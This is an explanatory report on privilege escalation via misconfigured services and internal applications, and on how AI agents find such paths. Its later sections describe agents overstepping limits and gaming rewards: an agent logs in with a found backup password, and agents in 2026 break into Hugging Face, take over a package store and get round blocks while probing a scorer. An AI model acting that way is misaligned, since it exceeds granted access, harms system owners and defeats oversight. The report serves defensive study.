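# AI-assisted privilege escalation through misconfigured services and vulnerable internal applications

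## What is privilege escalation, and where does an AI agent come in?

Privilege escalation occurs when an account or program gains rights on a computer system that the system's owner did not intend it to have. It is a common stage of a break-in, because intruders often start with the access of an ordinary user and want more. It can also happen without an intruder, when a person or program with a legitimate login reaches parts of the system the owner did not mean to open to them. Careless settings and software flaws both allow it.

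At an invented company, a junior sales employee's account can read a shared folder, as can every other account. Two years ago, an administrator set up a program to back up the company's databases each night, and left its settings file in that folder. The file contains the password to the program's account. Because the program has to copy every database, its account can read them all, including salaries and customer records. Anyone who can log in as the junior employee can therefore open the file, log in as the backup program and read every database, even though no software has malfunctioned.

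A *privilege* is permission to perform an action that affects security, such as reading other people's files or creating accounts. The backup password in this example is a *credential*, a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. The backup program logs in through a *service account*, which is an account for a program rather than a person. If an intruder has obtained the junior employee's login, it is their *foothold*, meaning their first and usually limited access. The chain from her account through the folder and the password to the databases is an *escalation path*. Real paths can run through several machines and accounts, and moving from one compromised machine or account to another is called *lateral movement*.

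None of the choices behind this path looks reckless by itself. Staff need somewhere to share files, a backup program must be able to read what it copies, and a program that runs overnight needs a stored credential because nobody is there to type one in. The weakness comes from storing that credential where everyone can read it.

The example is invented but ordinary. In October 2023 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a list of the ten most common misconfigurations their assessors found in large organisations. The assessors regularly found shared drives that held readable passwords for service accounts, web applications and even the administrators of whole networks. These passwords let them move quickly from an ordinary user's account to a powerful one. The advisory gives no rate more exact than "regularly", and many of the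 assessments were of Microsoft Windows networks, but CISA's teams alone had assessed more than 1,000 networks.

A stolen password also makes an intruder harder to identify because, as the two agencies point out, the system's logs show a valid account logging in but not who used it. At the invented company, the warning sign would be an unusual context for the login, such as the backup account logging in from a sales laptop at noon. The remedy is to change the password, store the new one where only the backup program can reach it, and check whether anyone has already used the old one.

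### Whose intention counts

The definition of privilege escalation depends on what the owner intended, and official definitions handle this differently. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *privilege* as a right to reach something otherwise restricted, and adds that an authority defines privileges and embodies them in policy or rules. The rules someone types into the machine can differ from what the authority decided. The company never decided that sales staff should read salaries, but its rules let them do so through one file.

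The *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), guidance from the US General Services Administration (GSA) for federal agencies, defines unauthorised escalation more narrowly, as exploiting "a bug or flaw" that allows a higher level of privilege than usual. Read strictly, this excludes the backup password, unless "flaw" includes a careless setting. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists both misconfigurations and vulnerabilities as common ways to escalate. This broader usage is more practical, because an owner whose salary records have leaked has the same problem whether the cause was a programming error or a misplaced file.

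GSA's playbook is more useful for deciding which accounts to worry about. Its signs of a privileged user include the ability to reset passwords, create accounts, change other people's access, and reach multiple data sets. The backup account has only the last of these abilities and can't change any settings, but it is still one of the most sensitive accounts in the company.

### Upwards, sideways and in

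Security testers distinguish between vertical and horizontal escalation. OWASP, a foundation that works on web application security, defines both in *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, a chapter of an archived guide. Escalation is *vertical* when someone reaches resources reserved for a more privileged account, and *horizontal* when someone reaches those of a similar account. The chapter's example of horizontal escalation is an online bank where one customer can see another customer's details. The junior employee's path to the databases is vertical. Opening the private files of a colleague with the same rank and the same kind of account would be horizontal.

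Horizontal escalation is often at least as serious as vertical escalation. At a bank, for example, it can expose other customers' accounts, which are most of what the bank has to protect. It can also lead to vertical escalation, since a junior employee who gets into a colleague's account may find a saved credential that grants higher privileges.

Escalation also differs from first entry, which comes before it. MITRE describes the usual order: intruders can often enter and explore a network with unprivileged access, but need higher permissions to carry out their aims. GSA describes the same sequence in four steps. The intruder compromises an ordinary user, looks for privileged accounts, compromises one of them, and then escalates to take over the network or its data. At the invented company, opening one file completes the second and third steps.

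Sometimes an attacker gets in and gains high privileges in a single step. In one case that NSA and CISA describe, the first account an assessment team captured already had administrative permissions, and the team controlled the whole domain (the set of Windows machines and accounts under one administration) in less than a business day. OWASP mentions a more extreme case, in which a remote attacker gains complete control without logging in at all, and ranks it as a greater degree of escalation than a logged-in user gaining some extra rights. The distinction between getting in and escalating helps defenders decide where to spend effort, because better protection against break-ins does nothing about the file in the folder, which an attacker who gets in can still use.

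### Misconfiguration and vulnerability

A *misconfiguration* is a setting that makes sound software less secure than it could be. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in the software itself that lets someone break its security rules. The readable password file is a misconfiguration because the file server correctly applied rules that gave too many accounts access. If the administrator had instead restricted the folder to the backup program, but a programming error in the file server let any account read it anyway, that would be a vulnerability, and even a careful check of the settings would not have revealed it.

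The practical difference is who can fix the problem. The company can correct its own folder the same day, but to fix the faulty file server it has to wait for the manufacturer to issue a corrected version and then install it. The two categories overlap when a patch is available but hasn't been installed. NSA and CISA count poor patching among their ten misconfigurations, although a missing patch leaves a vulnerability open. That seems fair, since the organisation is responsible for installing a patch once it exists. The agencies also put part of the blame for misconfigurations on manufacturers, who ship products with insecure settings and leave customers to find and change them.

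### Why internal applications are often softer

An *internal application* is software meant only for an organisation's own staff or machines, such as a wiki, a build server (which turns programmers' source code into finished programs), or a package store (which holds ready-made software components). Such applications often have weaker protection than the company's public website, largely for historical reasons. A public website is open to strangers, so its builders have to assume that some of them are hostile. The builders of a staff wiki could assume that anyone who reached it had already passed the company's outer defences, so they treated being on the network as permission to use the wiki.

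*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide, compares the trusted part of a network to an airport boarding area. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and aircrew in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have already passed it. Networks traditionally worked the same way, with a strong perimeter and access to a broad collection of resources for anyone logged in behind it. Firewalls at the edge help block attacks from the internet but are less useful for detecting or blocking attacks from inside. The guide says that, as a result, unauthorised lateral movement is one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

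Ward and Beyer of Google wrote in *BeyondCorp* (2014) that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has relatively easy access to a company's privileged internal network, and that mobile devices and cloud services were making the perimeter harder to enforce. Google chose to stop relying on a privileged internal network and to move its corporate applications onto the internet, where they could not depend on the perimeter for protection.

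The belief that outsiders cannot reach a system is also often wrong. NSA and CISA report that their assessors have often got into networks that control industrial equipment after being assured that these could not be connected to the office network. The assessors found links that someone had built for a special purpose, forgotten, or made by accident.

These sources explain why internal applications tend to be weaker, but they do not measure by how much. Rose and colleagues write that once attackers breach the perimeter, further lateral movement is "unhindered". That fits a network with no inner barriers better than one with some *segmentation*, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Some internal applications are very well maintained. It is safer to conclude that being on the internal network is no evidence of an application's quality, and that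 its owner has probably had fewer reasons to check.

### The agent

An *AI agent* is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The tools might let it read files, search a network or run other programs. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next. Unlike a backup script, which repeats the same steps every night, an agent can try another way when an action is refused. This ability is much of what makes agents useful, and it is also why they are relevant to privilege escalation.

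An AI agent has no access rights of its own. It acts through an account that somebody gives it, or through any credential it finds and uses, so the network treats it like any other program with a login. In 2022, GSA's playbook noted that a privileged account may belong to a "non-person entity", such as a machine identity or a "digital worker" that executes code. An agent that a company installs for its own staff already has access inside the company's network when it starts.

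Three different situations go under the heading of AI-assisted escalation, and all of them can happen at the invented company.

A criminal buys the junior employee's stolen password and has an agent work from her account. The agent reads through the shared folder, finds the backup password and copies the databases. In this case, the criminal uses the agent as a tool to do the searching they would otherwise have done by hand.

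Suppose instead that the company hires a security tester, who runs the same agent from the same account under a written agreement. The agent finds the same file, the tester reports it, and the administrator moves the password. This is still escalation, because the company never intended the account to have that access, but it has consented to the attempt.

In the last situation, nobody intends a break-in. The junior employee asks the company's own agent for a table of last year's sales by region. Her account can't access the sales database, so the agent searches the shared folder for another source, finds the backup password, logs in with it and delivers the table. She may never learn how it got the figures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents overstepped on a far larger scale when they went beyond a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

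The path is the same in all three cases, and so is the main log entry, which shows the backup account being used with the correct password. None of the agents created the weakness. Moving the password out of the folder and changing it would have closed this path to all of them, whoever gave the orders, and the company doesn't need to know anyone's motives to do it. *Least privilege*, the practice of giving each account only the rights its task needs, also works regardless of who gave the orders or why.

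Intent, or at least authority, starts to matter when the company asks whether anyone did wrong. Only the tester's permission makes the work a service rather than a crime, and that permission has limits. If the agreement covers the file server but excludes the databases, an agent that logs in to a database has exceeded its permission, even if an honest professional is running it.

The company's response also depends on who escalated the privileges. If it was a criminal, the company has to assume that the data is gone, that other footholds may exist, and that the person will try again. If it was a tester, a phone call can settle the matter. If it was the company's own agent, the company can stop the task, trace what the agent accessed or changed, and then review both its instructions and the account it used. The threat of prosecution may deter some criminals, but it has no obvious effect on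 an agent that was trying to complete a sales table.

A test in which someone instructs an agent to escalate privileges can show that the agent is able to, but it doesn't measure how often an agent given a different task would do so unasked. A low rate of unasked escalation is also little evidence of what a criminal could do with the same model.

Older guidance sorts harm from insiders into categories meant for people. GSA divides the misuse of privilege by employees and contractors into accidental, complacent and malicious. GSA's example of an accident is someone who deletes all the data with a single command. The sales-table agent's login with the backup password doesn't fit that category well, because the agent chose that step to reach its goal. The company doesn't need to decide whether a model can be careless or malicious in the way a person can. The administrator's part is easier to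 classify. GSA's examples of complacency include assigning privileges without proper review and sharing the passwords of system accounts, and he did the second two years ago when he left the settings file in the folder.

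## Which misconfigurations and internal applications give away more access than intended?

The backup password in the shared folder is an example of a fault that gives an ordinary account or program too much access. Seven kinds of fault cover much of what security assessors report, from accounts with unnecessary rights to cloud programs that use the identity of the machine they run on. In each case, an administrator wants to allow something reasonable, but the system allows more. Auditors can usually find the excess access by comparing what an account or program can do with what it needs to do.

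### Accounts with more rights than their work needs

At the invented company, an administrator lets a support technician read the finance folders for a three-month project. When the project ends, the technician moves to another team, but nobody removes the access because nothing has stopped working. NSA and CISA call this *privilege creep* and link it to the many changes of staff and duties in a growing organisation. Nested groups can hide the excess access. If the support group belongs to a larger group that can read the finance folders, every account added to the support group gets that access too, and the person who adds the account may never know.

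Service accounts often end up with too many rights because whoever installs a program isn't sure which rights it needs and grants full administrator rights to make sure it works. Anyone who takes over the program then has those rights too. NSA and CISA also warn against administrators using their privileged accounts for everyday work, since an intruder who controls a machine can steal the credentials of an administrator who is logged in to it.

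An audit compares the rights each account has, including those it gets through groups, with the rights it has used in recent months. The fix is to remove the unused rights and give administrators a second, ordinary account for everyday work.

This comparison will probably reveal unnecessary permissions in almost every account. Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 680,000 identities in cloud accounts for its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). It found that 99% of the users, roles and services had excessive permissions, some of them unused for 60 days or more. The figure is less useful for deciding which permissions to remove first, because it doesn't distinguish an unnecessary right to read a harmless log from an unnecessary right to create accounts.

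### Credentials left in files, logs and settings

An administrator may put a password in a program's settings file so that the program can log in by itself, but anyone who can read the file can use the password too, and that may be a whole department. Logs can cause the same problem. When a programmer turns on detailed logging to trace a fault, the program can write its own password into the log, and every system that stores a copy of the log then holds the password.

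In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard (USCG) reported that they had searched the network of a critical infrastructure organisation for intruders, at its invitation. They found no sign of any, but they did find scripts that set up administrator accounts on workstations and contained the passwords for those accounts in plain text. The organisation had authorised the scripts, and they worked as intended.

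Credentials are sometimes exposed outside the organisation, as in one Unit 42 investigation where sensitive cloud credentials were in a public code repository.

Automated scanners can search shared folders, source code, scripts and logs for text that looks like a password or key. The fix is to replace any exposed credential, because deleting the file doesn't remove copies, and to keep the new one in a vault, a program that releases it only to approved accounts.

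### One credential shared by many programs or machines

The administrator accounts that CISA and USCG found also used the same password on many workstations, and it never expired. A shared password lets support staff repair any machine without looking one up. With the organisation's permission, the team took a password from one script, logged in to a workstation and then connected to another as an administrator. Anyone who could read the script could have done the same on every workstation with that account. The organisation's servers did not have this weakness.

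Programs can share a credential too. On one of the organisation's servers, a central setting connected every website to the same database with the same credentials, unless a site had its own settings. This default saves work when someone adds a site, but an intruder who takes over the least protected site may be able to read the data of all the others. The database's log also can't show which site a request came from.

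In an audit, the warning signs of a shared credential are the same account name in several programs' settings, or one account that logs in from many machines. Each program and machine should have its own credential. For workstations, CISA and USCG recommend software that gives every machine a different administrator password and changes it automatically. Replacing a credential that many programs share takes more planning, because each program has to switch before the old credential stops working, and this gives administrators a reason to delay.

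### Administrator jobs that ordinary users can alter

A *scheduled job* is a program that the operating system starts at a set time. Suppose a server at the invented company runs one every night to delete temporary files. The job has administrator rights because the files belong to many people. The program is still in the folder where its author wrote it, which all staff can edit.

A scheduled job that runs with administrator rights gives those rights to whatever its program file contains when the job starts, even if the administrator meant them for one fixed task. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore decide what the server does as an administrator. The same weakness exists if ordinary users can't edit the program but can change its settings or the folder it sits in.

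To find such jobs, an auditor lists everything that runs with administrator rights and checks who can change its files, folders and schedule, which only administrators should be able to do. The job should also run under an account that can only delete temporary files, so that a mistake in the file permissions has less effect.

Little evidence shows how common this fault is. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives percentages for the techniques that worked in 145 security assessments. Weak file and system permissions are among the seven escalation techniques with roughly 5% or more each, and scheduled tasks account for 1.33%. CISA describes the percentages as success rates, but they add up to about 100, so they are better read as shares of all successful escalations than as the proportion of organisations with each fault. The companion report, CISA's *Fiscal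 Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), explains that assessors look for the easiest way in. An assessor who has already found an administrator's password has no need to look for a badly protected job.

### Internal applications with a default password or no login

Many manufacturers ship products with a built-in administrator account and a standard password, which they expect the customer to change after first logging in. NSA and CISA report that assessors and intruders regularly find these passwords with a simple web search, and that the affected products include network equipment, security cameras, phones and conference-room systems. The consequences are worst for software deployment tools, because whoever controls one can install and run programs on all the machines it manages.

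Companies usually leave the login off an internal application on purpose, so that colleagues can look things up quickly. But anything else on the network can then use it too, including a laptop an intruder controls. Visitors may also be able to do more than read. For example, a build server that shows its results without a login may let them change what it builds, and the company will then install the altered software on its own machines.

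Some applications have interfaces that their owners don't know about. Unit 42 investigated a customer's old third-party billing application and found an undocumented interface that was open to the internet and required no login. The customer's security tools did not detect use of the interface because the traffic looked like the application's normal activity. Unit 42 also found other serious flaws that had remained in the application for years because the customer could not inspect its code.

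An application the owner knows about is simple to audit. Someone opens it from an ordinary workstation without logging in, notes what a visitor can see and change, and checks whether the manufacturer's default account still works. The fix is to connect the application to the company's normal login and to change or disable the default account before anyone uses the application.

### Internal applications with flaws of their own

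Other internal applications give away access through vulnerabilities rather than settings. In vendor-supplied software, the flaw is often public and a patch may have existed for years. NSA and CISA's assessors frequently found unsupported versions of Windows that lacked critical updates from 2008 and 2017. Auditors compare each application's version with the vendor's list of security fixes. The organisation then installs the missing fixes, or replaces software that the vendor no longer supports.

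No vendor announces the flaws in an application that a company writes for its own staff, so someone has to look for them. Two design mistakes are particularly relevant to privilege escalation.

Some internal applications accept a user's identity without verifying it. Companies sometimes put a gateway in front of their internal applications so that each one doesn't need its own login. The gateway checks the user's password and passes the user's name to the application. If the application doesn't check that the name came from the gateway, anyone who can reach the application directly can claim to be its administrator.

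Certificate settings can have a similar effect. Windows networks can issue certificates, digital documents that prove an identity, and administrators want staff to be able to request their own. NSA and CISA teams have seen configurations that let an ordinary user obtain a certificate in the name of a privileged account.

The other mistake is to let an application fetch data for anyone who asks. A wiki, for example, might preview any web page that a user links to. The feature is meant for public pages, but the wiki's server can also reach internal addresses that the user can't, and it will fetch from those too unless someone has restricted it. Security specialists call this weakness *server-side request forgery*. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) includes it under broken access control, the first category on its list.

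A reviewer can find both mistakes by listing every place where the application takes an identity or an address from a request and testing whether the application checks it. The programmers then make the application verify that the identity came from the gateway and accept only approved addresses.

### Cloud and container workloads that inherit their host's identity

A *workload* is a program running on machines that a company owns or rents. Many workloads run in *containers*, which are packaged programs that share their host machine's operating system. A cloud provider can give the host its own identity and issue it short-lived credentials, so that programs on the host can reach other services without a stored password. This is a sensible way to keep passwords out of settings files, but it can create a new problem.

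The invented company moves two programs to one cloud machine. One produces invoices and has to read the customer database, so the administrator gives the machine's identity permission to read it. The other resizes pictures for the website. Unless the administrator restricts the picture program, it may also be able to use the machine's identity and read every customer's record. A program that fetches data for anyone is especially dangerous on such a machine, because it may be able to fetch the machine's temporary credential.

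An audit should check which identity each workload receives at runtime, because the workload's own settings may not show what it inherits from the host. The fix is to give each workload a separate identity with only the permissions it needs and to block its access to the host's identity.

Public figures on this fault are scarce. Palo Alto Networks mentions related research by Unit 42 on a single service, Google's Vertex AI, which is used to build and run AI models. There, permission to run custom jobs could be used to escalate privileges. The company's 99% figure suggests that an inherited cloud identity will often carry more permissions than necessary, but it doesn't measure how often workloads inherit one.

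### How common the faults are

The available figures measure different things, and none covers all seven faults. The October 2023 list by NSA and CISA is now three years old and does not rank its ten misconfigurations by priority. It includes excessive rights, readable credentials, default settings and missing patches, but none of its headings is specifically about cloud workloads.

In September 2024, CISA published more exact figures from 143 assessments that it and the Coast Guard carried out in the 2023 fiscal year. The teams used valid accounts in 41% of their successful attempts to enter a network. This category includes default administrator accounts, former employees' accounts that nobody had removed, and stolen accounts, and CISA doesn't give separate figures for them. In 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments, passwords were weak enough for the teams to get into domain administrator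 accounts by cracking password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. The organisations were government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, so the results may not apply to a small private company.

In a 2023 test of a health organisation, CISA's team could not get in by phishing. When it started from inside the network, it found several ways to take control of the whole domain through misconfigurations, weak passwords and other faults.

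For web applications, OWASP's 2025 list draws on a much larger sample, with test results for more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of them had some form of broken access control, meaning they failed to enforce what each user may do. Security misconfiguration affected 3.00% and moved from fifth place in 2021 to second. OWASP considers how easily an attacker can use a weakness and how much harm it does, as well as how common it is, so cryptographic failures came fourth even though they affected 3.80% of applications.

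The 3% rate is for each application, and most organisations have many. If a company had 100 applications, each with an independent 3% chance of a misconfiguration, the probability that at least one was misconfigured would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is only a rough guide, because real applications aren't independent, since the same team may repeat the same mistake in all of them. OWASP also doesn't report internal applications separately, and it acknowledges that its data is largely limited to weaknesses that automated tests can find. Such tests are poor at judging whether a particular employee should be able to read a particular record, so the 3.73% rate for broken access control may well be too low.

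Incident responders work with organisations that have already had a security incident, and their percentages are much higher. Palo Alto Networks reports that preventable gaps materially enabled the intrusion in over 90% of the more than 750 incidents that Unit 42 handled in 2025. These gaps include misconfigurations and excessive trust in accounts, but also missing security tools and poor monitoring, so the figure is not the share of incidents with one of the seven faults. The cases come from clients who needed outside help, and the company sells products meant to close such gaps. Even so, the result agrees with the findings of government assessors, who have no products to sell.

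Other recent statistics describe how intruders first get in. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the annual report's 19 years, more breaches began this way than with stolen credentials. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers investigations by its security business Mandiant, gives a very similar figure for exploited vulnerabilities. The two reports' results for credentials are harder to compare.

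| Source | Sample | Entry through a vulnerability | Entry through credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% |
| Google Cloud | Mandiant's investigations in 2025 where it could identify the entry route | 32% | 9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 incidents in 2025 | 22% | 65%, on a much wider definition |

The 65% covers all "identity-based techniques", which include phishing, guessed passwords and insiders, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026). The 9% reported by SecurityWeek covers stolen credentials alone. Verizon's figure fell to 13% partly because Verizon changed its method, according to Security Point Break (2026), a security news site.

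These statistics are a good reason to patch applications that outsiders can reach, but they are much less useful for understanding escalation. An intruder who enters through a vulnerability may then use a password from a shared folder, and a table of entry routes records only the vulnerability. Unit 42 looked at whole intrusions and found that weaknesses in accounts and credentials played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

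### Why the faults persist

Most of the fixes are well known, and some take only a few minutes. The faults persist partly because excess access is convenient and rarely causes complaints, whereas an employee with too few rights can't work and calls the help desk the same day.

NSA and CISA describe administrators who load a privileged account into an office scanner so that staff can save documents to a shared drive. The scanner only has to write to one folder, but the account can do far more. If the scanner still has its manufacturer's default password, anyone who logs in to it can use the privileged account to take over the domain.

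Old software is also hard to correct for other reasons. A company may keep an unsupported operating system because an application it depends on won't run on anything newer. Old mechanisms can also remain in use underneath new ones. Some government networks require a smart card instead of a password, but the system still keeps a password hash for each account, and an intruder who steals the hash can log in with it. NSA and CISA warn that these hashes may never change on a misconfigured network, in which case a stolen one works for as long as the account exists.

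Security Point Break reports that organisations patched more in 2025 but still didn't keep up with attackers. According to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), Verizon called the obstacles to managing vulnerabilities "discouraging, to say the least". There are also more settings to get right. OWASP was not surprised by the rise of misconfiguration, because programmers increasingly let configuration determine how an application behaves.

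Unclear ownership makes all of this worse. In one of Unit 42's cases, intruders used a compromised sales tool to reach an organisation's data in Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The review afterwards found nearly 100 other outside applications connected to the same data. Many were dormant or unmonitored, or belonged to former employees. An administrator who finds such a connection can't easily tell whether it is still needed, and removing it might break something. It is therefore safer for the administrator to leave it in place, even though this is less safe for the organisation. Palo Alto Networks similarly says that mixed ownership, old systems and uneven patching allow weaknesses to persist in large companies, even when they have plenty of money for security.

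The hardest faults to prevent come from changes that are safe on their own but unsafe in combination. In March, the invented company's database team lets a reporting program read the salary table, because the personnel department needs monthly totals. Only that department can log in to the program. In June, the web team removes the login so that a screen in the corridor can show the sales charts. The team confirms that the charts contain nothing confidential, but anyone on the network can now use the program to read salaries.

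Neither team was careless with its own change. To notice the problem in June, the web team would have had to check the database team's records to see what else the program could read. Palo Alto Networks warns that point-in-time audits rarely capture how such changes interact. An audit in May, for example, would have found a reporting program with a working login and a good reason to read the salary table.

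## How could an AI agent find and use such weaknesses?

Noticing that the reporting program exposes salaries requires reading about two separate changes and connecting them. An AI agent can do this kind of reading for as long as its operator pays for it.

### The agent's cycle

Suppose the security tester's agent starts from the junior employee's account. It looks at what the account can access, such as folders, internal applications and the documents in them. It then guesses where rights might be too broad, perhaps on the backup program's settings file. The agent opens the file to test the guess, records the result and uses it to choose the next guess. It looks elsewhere unless the file contains a password, in which case it can repeat the cycle from the backup account, which has access to things that the junior employee's account doesn't.

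The cycle is older than AI agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on automated *penetration testing*, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. It includes a conventional planning program that follows a similar cycle without a language model. Early systems with language models could only suggest the next step, and a person had to carry it out and report what happened, but an agent with tools does both itself.

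An agent can test a guess without causing damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 break-in. He said that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive request, it asked the service only to simulate the action. A defender who looked only for deleted files or stopped machines would have missed these tests.

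### Scanners, human testers and agents

A *vulnerability scanner* is a program that compares systems with a list of known patterns, such as software versions with published flaws. It is fast and applies the same checks to every machine, but it finds only weaknesses that somebody has described in advance. It might find the backup password, because many passwords in settings files look alike, but it would probably miss the reporting program, whose settings are all valid.

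A human tester can see that a sales screen in a corridor shouldn't give access to the salary table, because they understand what salaries are and who normally reads them. But people get tired, and few would examine hundreds of nearly identical servers with equal care.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with seven agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents had an advantage in systematic searching, in pursuing several leads at once and in cost. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. However, the agents reported more weaknesses that didn't exist and struggled with graphical interfaces. The study covered only one network, and the agents' shortcomings may be smaller now because agents have improved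 since 2025.

Unlike a scanner, an agent can read material that nobody prepared for it. When an internal application refuses a request, a scanner may record only the refusal. An agent can read the whole error message, which may name the group that has access, and then look for that group in the staff wiki. The remedy is to show users a short message and keep the details in a log that only administrators can read.

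An agent can also connect facts from different systems. He and colleagues point out that when services rely on each other's permissions, the system as a whole can contain escalation paths that no single service has on its own. At the invented company, an agent could read the database team's notes from March and the web team's notes from June within minutes of each other. OpenAI warned in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into paths that someone assessing each weakness separately may not see.

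Persistence matters too. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agent over four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour. Most produced no useful result. The agent switched to another channel when the company blocked one, and it repeatedly returned to earlier leads. Each of its short-lived working environments started from scratch, but it rebuilt its tools and continued. Agents can also work in parallel and share what they find, so if one discovers a password, the rest can use it immediately.

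Hugging Face concluded that a capable human could have found and used the same flaws in its systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise says that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. This fits the weaknesses at Hugging Face, which included overly broad access and long-lived credentials, but it fits less well with events inside OpenAI, where the agents also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a package store.

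### Where agents fail

Agents can lose track of what they have already learned. *Context* is the text that a model can take into account at one time. In a long task, early findings may drop out of it or get lost among later ones. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) classified the causes of failure in 195 penetration tests with early models. Lost context was the most common cause, with 74 cases. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five systems and found a similar problem. Some agents found a credential early but no longer had it when they needed it. Others completed each stage of a break-in but failed to connect them.

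Agents often repeat steps that have already failed. In *PenTest2.0* (2025), a small model working on privilege escalation kept suggesting the same failed command. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) attributed 68% of such loops to instructions that didn't specify when to stop, and 22% to parts of the system that didn't share their results.

Agents also draw false conclusions. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) analysed the logs of an agent called VulnBot, which sometimes declared success when it had only worked out what to do. It also searched its own machine after mistaking it for the target. The paper's own system, which keeps a structured record of its progress, made far fewer such mistakes. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 agent runs and found a related habit, in which models replaced something they couldn't find with a plausible alternative.

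The most harmful false conclusion may be one that OpenAI's agents reached in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes the case. The agents were taking a security test, and within hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any of its tasks. They didn't submit these answers, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer reached improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

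Finally, agents can be easy to notice. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert after agents scanned the company's research network for services that would respond. About a week later, the agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working, and an investigation found that they had taken control of it. PenTest2.0's model occasionally proposed compressing every file on a machine, which could have crashed the machine. But heavy activity doesn't always help the defender. OpenAI's staff looked into the first alert and let the test continue, and Hugging Face found that thousands of failed actions hid the few that worked.

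Much of this evidence comes from older systems. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared an older penetration-testing agent with a newer, more autonomous one on practice machines. The older agent spent about two-thirds of one run repeating earlier work as though it had never done it. The researchers could analyse only the older agent's failures, because the newer one succeeded in every trial they counted on those machines. However, practice machines are designed with a way in, which a company's systems may lack.

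### What repeated attempts add up to

An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if it can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to use a weakness has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

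That calculation assumes the system has a usable weakness. If half of all systems have none, the chance of success on a randomly chosen system is half of 87%, or about 43%. More attempts can't raise it above 50%, because they always fail on systems without a usable weakness.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a folder contains no password, searching it again won't help. Suppose the 100 attempts are ten ideas tried ten times each, and an idea that fails once always fails. The chance of success on a system with a weakness is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or only about 18%.

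*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes agents making long series of retries that differed only superficially and failed in the same way. One run spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials without obtaining any. *MazeRunner* (2026) suggests that this happens because a growing record of failures on one task draws the agent's attention further into that task, until it invents redundant work. Running many copies of the same model doesn't fully solve the problem, since they are likely to have similar ideas. One agent that METR studied, which was coordinating hundreds of others, reported "too many duplicate efforts".

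Dependence between attempts can also help the intruder. A failed attempt may reveal something that makes the next one more likely to work, and one agent's discovery can improve the chances of all the others. The real chance of success could therefore be higher or lower than 87%. The figure is most useful for showing how quickly a small chance grows with repetition, and for comparing two kinds of defence.

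A defender can limit the number of attempts or remove the weaknesses. The table gives the probability that an agent succeeds on a randomly chosen system, assuming the same 2% chance and independence.

| Defence | Agent that would make 100 attempts | Agent that would make 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, with half of all systems weak | 43% | 50% |
| Halve the number of attempts | 32% | 50% |
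| Remove the weakness from half of the weak systems | 22% | 25% |

Halving the attempts makes almost no difference against the more persistent agent, because 500 attempts are still more than enough. Removing weaknesses halves the risk in both cases. Limits on attempts still help, because they slow an intruder and give the defender time to notice. At the invented company, though, a limit on failed logins would never take effect, because the agent logs in only once, with the correct password.

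### Why an agent may escalate without being told to

The company's own agent used the backup password to make the sales table when its direct route was blocked. The junior employee would judge only the result, and the shared folder provided another way to produce it. OpenAI's report describes similar conditions in the months before the Hugging Face break-in.

In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, one of the few services it could access. The attempt failed, but other agents had succeeded by the end of the month.

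Training can make this behaviour more common. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results, which makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. If the reward depends only on the result, it also strengthens improper methods that achieve it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received the reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

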